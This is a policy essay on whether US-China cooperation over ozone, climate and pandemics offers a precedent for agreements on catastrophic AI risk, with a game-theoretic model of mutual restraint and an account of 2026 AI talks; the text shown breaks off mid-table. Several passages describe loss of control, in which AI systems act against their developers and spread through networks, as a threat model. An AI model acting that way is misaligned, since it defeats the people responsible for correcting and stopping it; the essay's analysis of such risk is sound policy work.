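# Why cooperation on ozone, climate and pandemics may not carry over to AI risk

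## The argument from precedent and what the three precedents achieved

The argument from precedent is that rival states can cooperate on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) because they cooperated on earlier shared threats. People who make it usually have the United States and China in mind, since companies there build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They most often cite the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change and infectious disease. In all three cases, governments that distrusted one another signed treaties and kept meeting under them for decades. The treaties varied considerably in how much they changed what governments and industries did.

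### The argument step by step

Thomas Greminger, in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), gives a compact version. Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and he was responding to President Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". He expects sceptics to object that the world is too divided for new agreements. His answer is historical, and it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

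1. Ozone depletion, infectious disease and climate change threatened states with fundamentally different world views.
2. Those states still found ways to tackle the threats together, because each saw its own interest in doing so.
3. Unrestrained AI development also threatens every state, and no responsible government wants a catastrophe.
4. When rivals perceive a threat in common, that perception may be enough to make them cooperate.
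5. Therefore the United States and China can cooperate on catastrophic AI risk.

Greminger also lists nuclear proliferation among his precedents, but that case is different because the dangerous thing was a weapon from the start. He cites two recent agreements, the UN Convention against Cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation, as signs that states still make such deals.

Some people reject premise 3 because they doubt that AI poses a danger on this scale. If one accepts it, the argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 4. In premise 4, Greminger claims only that rivals who see the same danger may, for that reason alone, agree to talk. Agreeing to talk is a small step, and the American and Chinese governments took it in September 2026. But Greminger also backs a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, proposed by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, under which states would agree on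 what counts as an extreme risk, adopt minimum safeguards and respond together when something goes wrong. Minimum safeguards limit what somebody may do, so to support the compact, the precedents have to show that rivals accepted limits and then kept to them.

The main objection to premise 4 is that a shared threat was never enough by itself. On this view, the earlier cooperation also depended on four conditions: scientists could measure the threat, the restricted activity (such as making a chemical or burning a fuel) had little strategic value, substitutes existed, and outsiders could check compliance. If AI does not meet these conditions, the conclusion could be false even if premises 1 to 3 are true.

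Other advocates rely less on history. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, argues from self-interest that the two governments need not trust each other so long as both understand how severe the danger is. Xiao (2026), writing from China's Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, arguing that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Precedent still gives such arguments some support, because it is the best available evidence that this kind of self-interest has moved rival governments before.

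### Loss of control and misuse

Premise 3 treats two dangers as one, though they call for different kinds of agreement. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Misuse means that a system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. For example, a criminal group might use a model to break into a hospital network, or a terrorist might ask one for guidance on making a pathogen. Greminger warns that people may lose control of autonomous systems altogether, but he also worries about AI "in the wrong hands" and about keeping the most powerful models away from malign actors.

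The American and Chinese governments both want to prevent misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, and much of what they would need to do (guarding the models, screening users, passing on warnings) leaves their own companies free to build more capable systems. Loss of control, however, could begin inside a leading laboratory in either country, during work that the government supports, and preventing it may mean slowing or limiting that work. The ozone and climate cases are closer parallels to loss of control, since in both the harm was an unintended by-product of an industry that governments valued. They offer little guidance on joint action against criminals and terrorists, for which cooperation on drug trafficking would be a better model.

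Officials also mix the two dangers. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, by China's account of the September summit, President Xi Jinping told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put both uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors on a possible agenda. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different definitions of "loss of control" in use in China, so two governments could sign a statement against it and mean different things.

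### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for decades the standard chemicals in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to study the problem and share what they learned, but did not agree to cut CFCs. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed its parties to halving their use of CFCs over about twelve years.

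From that modest start, the parties amended the protocol five times to add chemicals and adjusted it six times to bring deadlines forward. Every country has joined. Production and use of nearly 100 controlled chemicals have fallen by close to 100%, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2066, with the hole over Antarctica closing last. In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, replacement chemicals that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. 172 countries, including the United States and China, had ratified that change by January 2026.

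The United States pressed for the treaty from early on. It had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and President Ronald Reagan's government helped negotiate the protocol, which the Senate approved 83 to 0. China did not join until 1991, after the richer parties had agreed to pay for developing countries' conversion to other chemicals, and it had the longer deadlines that the protocol gives such countries. Its CFC output grew through much of the 1990s. In 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline, it shut down its remaining production, except for small amounts for essential uses.

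Few treaties have achieved as good an environmental result as the Montreal Protocol, but it is weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals than that result suggests. The United States' rival in 1987 was the Soviet Union, which did join, and negotiators even wrote in an allowance for factories already scheduled under the Soviet five-year plan. China was then a poor country with a small chemical industry, and nobody in Washington regarded it as a competitor for technological leadership. The ozone case shows that states with hostile political systems can give something up together, but not that the United States and China can do so as peers.

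### Climate change

The climate record comes closer to a test of that. In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the United States and China accepted the aim of preventing dangerous warming and agreed to report their emissions, but did not commit to binding cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, but only for industrialised countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Americans repeatedly complained that China had no target. For most of the next two decades, each government could point to the other as a reason to wait.

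The deadlock eased in November 2014, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi announced national goals together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China would stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and raise the share of non-fossil energy to about 20%. The announcement helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later, and the two presidents submitted their ratification documents together in September 2016. Under the agreement, each state chooses its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years, but faces no penalty for missing a target.

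A dispute unrelated to the climate then interrupted cooperation between the two governments. In early August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its own. On 5 August, China's foreign ministry announced retaliatory measures that included suspending climate talks with the United States. The talks resumed in November, after Xi met President Joe Biden in Bali, so the damage was limited. But the episode casts some doubt on premise 4, because China suspended the talks as a sanction even though both governments still recognised the threat from warming.

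American politics did more lasting harm. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention. China has stayed in both, and in 2025 it announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7–10% below their peak by 2035.

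Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 75% between 1990 and 2024, but projected warming has fallen. Early scenarios had the world 4 to 7°C warmer by 2100, while current projections run from about 2.7 to 3.2°C. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to the treaties, because cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also account for part of it. Their costs fell partly because of industrial competition, much of it Chinese.

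### Pandemics

The rules on infectious disease also grew out of a failure. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, Chinese officials withheld information for months. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the revised International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, including the United States and China. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may amount to an international emergency, and it must maintain the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect one. The WHO cannot punish a government that breaks these rules.

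These rules had been in force for over twelve years when COVID-19 broke out, and few people think they worked well during the pandemic. Many countries had not built the capacities they had promised. The WHO and several governments complained that information from China was slow or partial, and the dispute over evidence on the origin of the virus remains unresolved. The WHO has recorded more than seven million deaths from COVID-19.

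Governments then negotiated a further treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. China supported it, but the United States had already withdrawn from the negotiations. Governments put the hardest part of the bargain in an annex on pathogen sharing. Under the annex, countries that promptly provide virus samples and genetic sequences would receive vaccines and medicines in return. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output during a pandemic available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Governments can sign the agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the annex, for which it set a target date of May 2026. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

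The American withdrawal went beyond that one text. Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO, and Biden cancelled it. Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office, in January 2025, complaining among other things that China paid far less into the organisation than the United States did. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026, five days before the American exit from the Paris Agreement. His government also rejected the Assembly's 2024 amendments to the health regulations. Chatham House, a British research institute, judges that these departures have undermined existing institutions of international governance, while China continues to strengthen its own parallel systems.

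Premise 2 is true in that states did act together on all three threats, but joint action came close to removing the danger only in the case of ozone. On climate, the two governments accepted weak obligations, and one of them has left. On pandemics, they accepted a stronger duty to report, which failed in the emergency it was meant for. An advocate could fairly reply that even a weak regime is better than none, and the lower warming projections give that reply some support, but it is a more modest claim than the one Greminger draws from the same history.

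### US–China talks on AI up to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI, and noted that the Geneva talks did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Xiao pointed out that more than two years passed without another official session. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

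The new dialogue developed during the trade negotiations of 20 to 23 September, led by Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's Ministry of Commerce said the dialogue was part of the trade consultation mechanism and counted an exchange held that week as its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After the Washington summit that followed, each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews printed both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council described the same dialogue and channel but used the term AI, as did the Chinese state news agency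 Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

Neither government explained in detail what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Earlier that month the Center for American Progress had asked for five results: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group with a date for its next meeting, a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a presidential statement on loss of control. Of these, the governments announced the emergency line and a date for the next meeting. They did not offer to limit development. On 8 September Bessent had told an audience that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

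The link to trade makes the dialogue easier to hold but also more fragile. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, discussing what appear to be the 2024 talks, suggested that Chinese officials saw them much as they had seen the climate dialogues, as both a technical discussion and a pillar of the wider relationship. China suspended climate talks of that kind in 2022. There is some evidence of resilience, though. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and AI stayed on the agenda.

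Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his APEC remarks, VOA reported. The Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel on the day of the meeting.

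Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how the two countries would apply them. At the same press conference, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That article quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who thinks the United States aims to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

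Bessent reported a more specific understanding on the same day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The two presidents did issue a written declaration with Russia's Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep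 humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Even if put in writing, this understanding would address only part of the problem, because it covers only what commanders choose to delegate to machines. A developer could lose control of a frontier system without anyone having delegated anything to it. None of the arrangements announced so far would require either country to train or run its systems differently.

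The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. The United States will hand the G20 presidency to Britain there. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "pact" on common AI standards ready for the following summit, in Manchester in November 2027, and would need both American and Chinese consent. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, he will probably start private conversations in Miami rather than make any substantial move.

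## How a shared threat gives rivals a reason to restrain themselves

A government can expect serious harm from an activity and still have no good reason to give it up. Greminger's claim that a common threat may be enough to make rivals cooperate does not account for this. If a government stops while its rivals carry on, it bears the full burden of stopping and may get little protection in return. If its rivals stop while it carries on, it gets the protection without giving anything up. Economists call such protection a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it, and they call taking the benefit without contributing free riding.

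### Whose effort counts

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett divides global public goods into three kinds according to whose effort decides the outcome. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) lists the following examples from a talk he gave. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. One state with the right rocket can protect everyone, and it would gain enough to justify acting even if no other state shared the bill. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, the country that does least to stop the virus, because polio can spread again from any country where it still circulates.

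Loss of control looks most like polio, a weakest-link problem, because one advanced laboratory that cuts corners can put everyone at risk. If one developer loses control of a system capable enough to spread through computer networks and do damage worldwide, other developers' care does not undo the damage. The comparison is inexact because developing a dependable method of controlling AI systems would take only a single best effort, provided the inventor shared it. The danger may also grow with the number of risky projects, in which case each cancelled project would help a little, as each cut in emissions does.

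In a weakest-link problem, one state's carelessness is enough to cause a catastrophe that harms every state, including itself. Each state therefore has less to gain from free riding, and has a reason to be careful if it expects the others to be careful too. If it doubts them, it loses most of that reason, because its own care cannot protect it from their carelessness.

Barrett has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, which he describes as agreeing what states ought not to do. Limits on AI development would also belong in this category. It is harder to check that others are holding back on AI than that they have carried out a vaccination campaign, because a campaign leaves records and immune children, while a training run that a company decided against leaves nothing to inspect.

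### Why the United States accepted one treaty and refused another

The United States did not need to trust anyone on ozone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), reprints the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1988 estimates for the Montreal Protocol, taken from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. Sunstein compares them with figures for the Kyoto Protocol, compiled from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives the expected benefits and costs to the United States alone, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 for Kyoto).

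| Treaty | Benefit if all parties comply | Benefit if only the US complies | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 0 | 325 |

If the United States had cut CFCs as the Montreal Protocol required and no other country had done anything, it would still have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent. The EPA based the benefits on avoided illness. It projected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut in CFCs.

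The treaty was still worth having, because American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage. By 2050 the ozone layer was expected to shrink by 15.7% if nobody acted, by 10.4% if only the United States did, and by 1.9% under the protocol. For 2100 the figures were 50%, 49% and 1.2%. Growing CFC use elsewhere, especially in developing countries, would have cancelled out nearly all the benefit of the American cuts.

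The final text of the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) is dated 1 August, more than four months after the Senate approved the treaty, so it cannot have settled the American position. An earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers probably had more influence. Sunstein recounts that Reagan's officials disagreed sharply in 1987 until the council concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than CFC controls would cost.

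Much of the benefit was also generations away. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, stresses that officials chose to give future generations equal weight, and a higher discount rate would have shrunk the benefits. Richard Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the protocol imposed substantial short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers". Even if the EPA's estimate of the benefit of acting alone was ten times too high, the benefit would still have been more than six times the cost.

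By Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates, the United States would have lost money under the Kyoto Protocol even if every party had complied. They expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. They estimated the American cost at $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Sunstein does not vouch for these numbers, and he cites economists who put the damage from climate change much higher. He claims that people in Washington believed similar numbers when they made their decisions.

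The climate projections also show how unevenly a shared threat can fall. With 2.5°C of warming, Nordhaus and Boyer expected India to lose 4.93% of its GDP, the United States 0.45% and China 0.22%. The two largest emitters were among the countries expected to lose the least. AI may give rivals more reason to restrain themselves, because if loss of control would spare nobody, the countries that create the danger would also suffer from it.

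Sunstein concludes that neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Kyoto Protocol solved a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Cutting CFCs was in the United States' interest whatever other countries did, while complying with Kyoto was against its interest even if everyone else complied. Restraint on AI probably falls between the two. It could benefit a state greatly if its rival joins in, but leave it worse off if the rival does not.

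### A model of two rivals

A simple model shows when restraint makes sense in that situation. Two states each choose whether to restrain the restricted activity or continue it. Since this is a weakest-link problem, they avoid the catastrophe only if both restrain. From the point of view of one of them, the choice depends on five quantities:

- B is the loss that mutual restraint avoids.
- q is the probability, in this state's judgement, that the threat is real.
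- c is the cost of restraint, such as lost income, which the state pays whatever its rival does.
- r is what a state loses to its rival by restraining alone. The rival gains the same amount.
- p is the probability that the rival restrains.

Take the outcome in which both continue as zero. Mutual restraint is then worth qB − c. Restraining alone is worth −c − r, because the state pays for restraint, falls behind and gets no protection. Continuing while the rival restrains is worth r. Weighting each outcome by its probability, restraint is worth

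p(qB − c) + (1 − p)(−c − r)

and continuing is worth pr. Setting the first expression equal to or greater than the second and simplifying, restraint pays when

pqB ≥ c + r

A state that restrains itself loses the full r whatever its rival does. If the rival continues, the state falls behind by r, and if the rival also restrains itself, the state gives up a possible lead of r. Dividing both sides by qB gives the lowest value of p at which restraint is worthwhile, (c + r)/qB.

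The table works this out for three sets of invented numbers, all with B = 100.

| | Certain threat, cheap restraint | Likely threat, costly restraint | Doubtful threat, costly restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | q = 1, c = 1, r = 0 | q = 0.8, c = 20, r = 40 | q = 0.5, c = 20, r = 40 |
| Both restrain | 99 | 60 | 30 |
| This state restrains alone | −1 | −60 | −60 |
| Only the rival restrains | 0 | 40 | 40 |
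| Both continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest p at which restraint pays | 0.01 | 0.75 | none (1.2) |

When the threat is certain and restraint is cheap, a state should restrain itself even if it is almost sure that its rival will not. The EPA's ozone figures are close to this case, with a cost below 1% of the benefit of full compliance. Benedick's point about speculative dangers makes little difference, because if the probability that the threat is real (q) falls to 0.5, the required probability that the rival restrains itself (p) rises only to 0.02.

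When the threat is likely but restraint requires a large sacrifice, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Each would be 60 better off if both restrained themselves, while a state that cheated as its rival held back would gain only 40. But a state that is 70% sure its rival will hold back should still continue. The situation is stable if both states restrain themselves, and also if both continue. Talks and inspections could lead both to restrain themselves by making each more confident that the other will.

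If q then drops to 0.5, no amount of trust is enough, because p would have to be 1.2 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Both states would still gain 30 from mutual restraint, but each gets 40 by continuing while the other restrains. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance is not enough. It shrinks the advantage of continuing from 60, when the rival is sure to continue, to 10, when the rival is sure to restrain, but it does not remove it. Only a change in q, c, r or B would. (Florian Jehn, in a 2026 essay on the Montreal Protocol, cites similar work by Barrett on how uncertainty about a danger threshold undermines climate agreements.)

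### Where the four conditions come in

Each of the four conditions changes at least one of these quantities. A measurable threat can raise q and bring the two governments' estimates closer together. That matters because the inequality has to hold for both governments, so the less convinced one can block an agreement. Low strategic value keeps r small. Substitutes reduce c, and they also reduce r if they bring the same military or economic advantages. Checks on compliance raise p. They may also limit r, because a state that discovers cheating early can resume before it falls far behind.

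Recent statements in Washington fit this scheme well. Bessent said the Chinese won't pause, which amounts to claiming that p is close to zero, and Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins," which amounts to claiming that r is very large.

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. In the case of a likely threat and costly restraint, cutting what a state loses by falling behind (r) from 40 to 10 lowers the required p from 0.75 to about 0.38. With these numbers, that does more than removing all doubt about the threat, which alone would lower the required p only to 0.6. Other numbers could reverse that order.

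None of the conditions concerns B, which gives advocates of cooperation a good reply. If loss of control could kill everyone, B is much larger than 100. If B is 10,000 and the other values remain the least favourable in the table (q = 0.5, c = 20, r = 40), the required p is just 0.012. On this reasoning, a shared threat would be enough if it were severe enough.

The reply works only if r does not change. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the loser may think losing is almost as bad as the catastrophe itself. If r is 5,000, half of B, then again no p is high enough. The advocate therefore has to show that the danger is extreme, that the people deciding see it that way, and that they consider it much worse than defeat by the other side.

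### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is any benefit from acting alone. In the model, one state's restraint protects nobody, but the United States had a great deal to gain from cutting its own CFCs. Restraint on AI by one state could also bring some protection. Suppose each state's programme independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both continue, the overall risk is 19%, and if one stops it is 10%, so stopping alone removes nearly half the danger. If each programme had a 90% chance, one state's stopping would lower the risk only from 99% to 90%. The model therefore describes very dangerous systems better than moderately dangerous ones.

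It also treats the decision as a single choice, whereas governments deal with each other for decades. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that no third party can enforce agreements between countries, so each country must find it in its own interest to keep them. Reciprocity can provide that interest, because a state that cheats this year can expect its rival to stop holding back next year. Cooperation can therefore survive even in a prisoner's dilemma. But this threat deters cheating only if the rival discovers the cheating before the cheat's lead is too great to close, and early discovery may be harder to count on in AI than it was with refrigerants.

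Cooperation is usually harder with more than two players. Barrett thinks it is a gross error to assume that every such problem involves just two countries, and sees a huge difference between two players and three. Suppose a state needs to be 75% confident that all its rivals will restrain themselves, and that each rival decides independently. If it has one rival, it needs 75% confidence in that rival. If it has two, it needs about 87% confidence in each, and if it has ten, about 97%. It helps that few countries are near the AI frontier for now, but that number may grow.

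The two states may also differ in what they stand to gain or lose from restraint. The leader in AI could lose its lead, while the follower may welcome a pause that gives it time to catch up, or resent one that keeps it in second place. Side payments can even out some differences, as they did when richer countries paid for poorer ones to give up CFCs, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or China accepting money to slow its AI programme.

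Finally, the model assumes that a state adds up its national costs and benefits and acts on the total. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment on Sunstein's paper, argues that such totals are of limited value in judging whether Washington will act. This objection applies at least as strongly to AI. A few large companies would bear much of the cost of restraint and notice it at once, while everyone would share the benefit, a disaster that did not happen.

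### Three cases and four conditions

Even if governments do reason roughly like this, three past cases are too few to isolate the effect of each of the four conditions. Sunstein warns that his comparison of Montreal and Kyoto rests on only two data points, and adding infectious disease makes three. If each condition is simply present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. All four conditions held reasonably well in the ozone case, so we cannot tell from its success whether all four were needed or whether the low cost of restraint would have been enough on its own.

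Another explanation of that success is American power, which Murat Birdal emphasises in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection*. The United States was a "privileged actor", which stood to gain from regulating CFCs even if it acted alone and was strong enough to punish states that did not cooperate. Sunstein too gives much of the credit to American officials, who proposed cuts of 95% when the European Community wanted only a freeze. If this is the main explanation, the ozone precedent gives little reason for optimism about AI, since Trump opposes regulating it globally.

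Industry structure may have mattered more. The International Science Council (2022) notes that a few companies and sectors dominated the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. Jehn adds that the companies that made CFCs also made many other chemicals, and that they backed the phase-out once they had found substitutes. Few companies can build frontier AI, which makes an agreement easier in one way, but several of them have no other business.

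Both also credit the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that hadn't joined. In *Montreal Protocol*, Banerjee (2025) puts more weight on public awareness, the fund for developing countries and flexible timetables. The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor, whose work the International Science Council describes, think the treaty succeeded because it let companies and regulators experiment and learn.

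The treaty may even have done less than it seems. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, analyzed the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s and found them consistent with each country pursuing its own interest. This finding fits the EPA's figures for the United States. But as Sunstein points out, it does not show that countries would have made the same cuts with no treaty in prospect, since some may have acted early because they expected one.

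Several of these explanations fit the four conditions. Trade restrictions make continuing less attractive, which works like a lower c or r. Having few producers makes compliance easier to check, which raises p. But American leadership is a separate factor, and the historical record doesn't show how much it contributed compared with the rest.

The framework therefore cannot prove why Montreal succeeded or predict what the United States and China will do, but it is useful for testing the argument from precedent. In Montreal's case, restraint required little sacrifice, little strategic advantage was at stake, and the leading power gained from acting alone. Anyone who cites Montreal as a precedent for AI needs to argue either that the same conditions hold for AI, or that the danger is so great, and the rival so likely to restrain itself, that the differences do not matter. Readers can check each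 of these claims against evidence about AI without first settling which condition mattered most in 1987.

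## How well the threat can be measured

Measurement can bring two governments' estimates of a threat closer together. Scientists may work out how the restricted activity does damage, track a trend towards harm (such as the build-up of a gas in the air), or observe the harm itself. For ozone, scientists did all three between 1974 and 1988, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol about six months before the work was complete.

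### Ozone from 1974 to 1988

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out the mechanism in 1974. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over many years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

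A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a stray oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound. Chemists could test these reactions in a laboratory.

The trend in CFCs was easy to follow. The British scientist James Lovelock found them in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica, and manufacturers knew roughly how much they had sold.

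Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and the predictions kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of about 16%, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. The American CFC industry, which then accounted for about a third of world production and use, resisted controls, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

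In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published readings from Halley, a research station where the survey had measured ozone since 1957. October ozone had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted a loss that large or that early. An American satellite had recorded similar values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA rechecked the data, it found that the ozone hole covered most of Antarctica.

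Scientists now had evidence of harm but disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, which they thought became far more destructive on the surfaces of polar ice clouds. Others suspected that changed winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. In August and September 1987, NASA flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the hole to find out. If CFCs were to blame, chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) should rise where ozone fell. On 16 September the instruments recorded chlorine monoxide climbing steeply at the edge of the hole as ozone dropped, in almost a mirror image. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the same day, before seeing the result.

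The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported on 15 March 1988, the day after the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol. It concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found that ozone had declined by 1.7–3% over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere since 1969. Within two weeks, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

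The negotiators also had a way to estimate the harm caused by the activity they were restricting. As the Stimson Center explains, the protocol weights each chemical by its potential to destroy ozone. CFC-11, a common foam-blowing agent, counts as 1 per tonne, and the fire-extinguishing gas halon-1301 counts as 10. Scientists could estimate how much ozone loss a production limit would prevent, and the EPA could then estimate the number of skin cancer deaths.

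### Outbreaks and warming

Outbreaks are easy to measure once they have begun. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, within weeks of the first known cases, and health agencies were soon counting infections and deaths. Measurement is weakest at the start, when it depends on the government of the country where the outbreak begins. Before an outbreak, nobody can estimate precisely how likely a particular animal market or laboratory is to cause a pandemic. This may be one reason governments accepted a duty to report outbreaks but few limits on the activities that might start them.

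Scientists measure warming about as well as they measured ozone loss. They have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Instruments in Hawaii have tracked its rise since 1958, from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Countries have still cooperated much less on climate than on ozone, so good measurement is not enough to secure cooperation.

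Climate scientists think that some parts of the climate system, such as the polar ice sheets, may tip into rapid and irreversible change, but they cannot measure well where the tipping points are. Estimates for the ice sheets range from 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, ran a series of experiments to test how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

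### Doubt about where the danger starts

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

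In the simplest version, the group's target was 150 chips. Each player ended with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. In the other versions, the players knew only the range in which the target lay, and a computer drew the number after they had paid. They could announce non-binding pledges beforehand. Ten groups played each version.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
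|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
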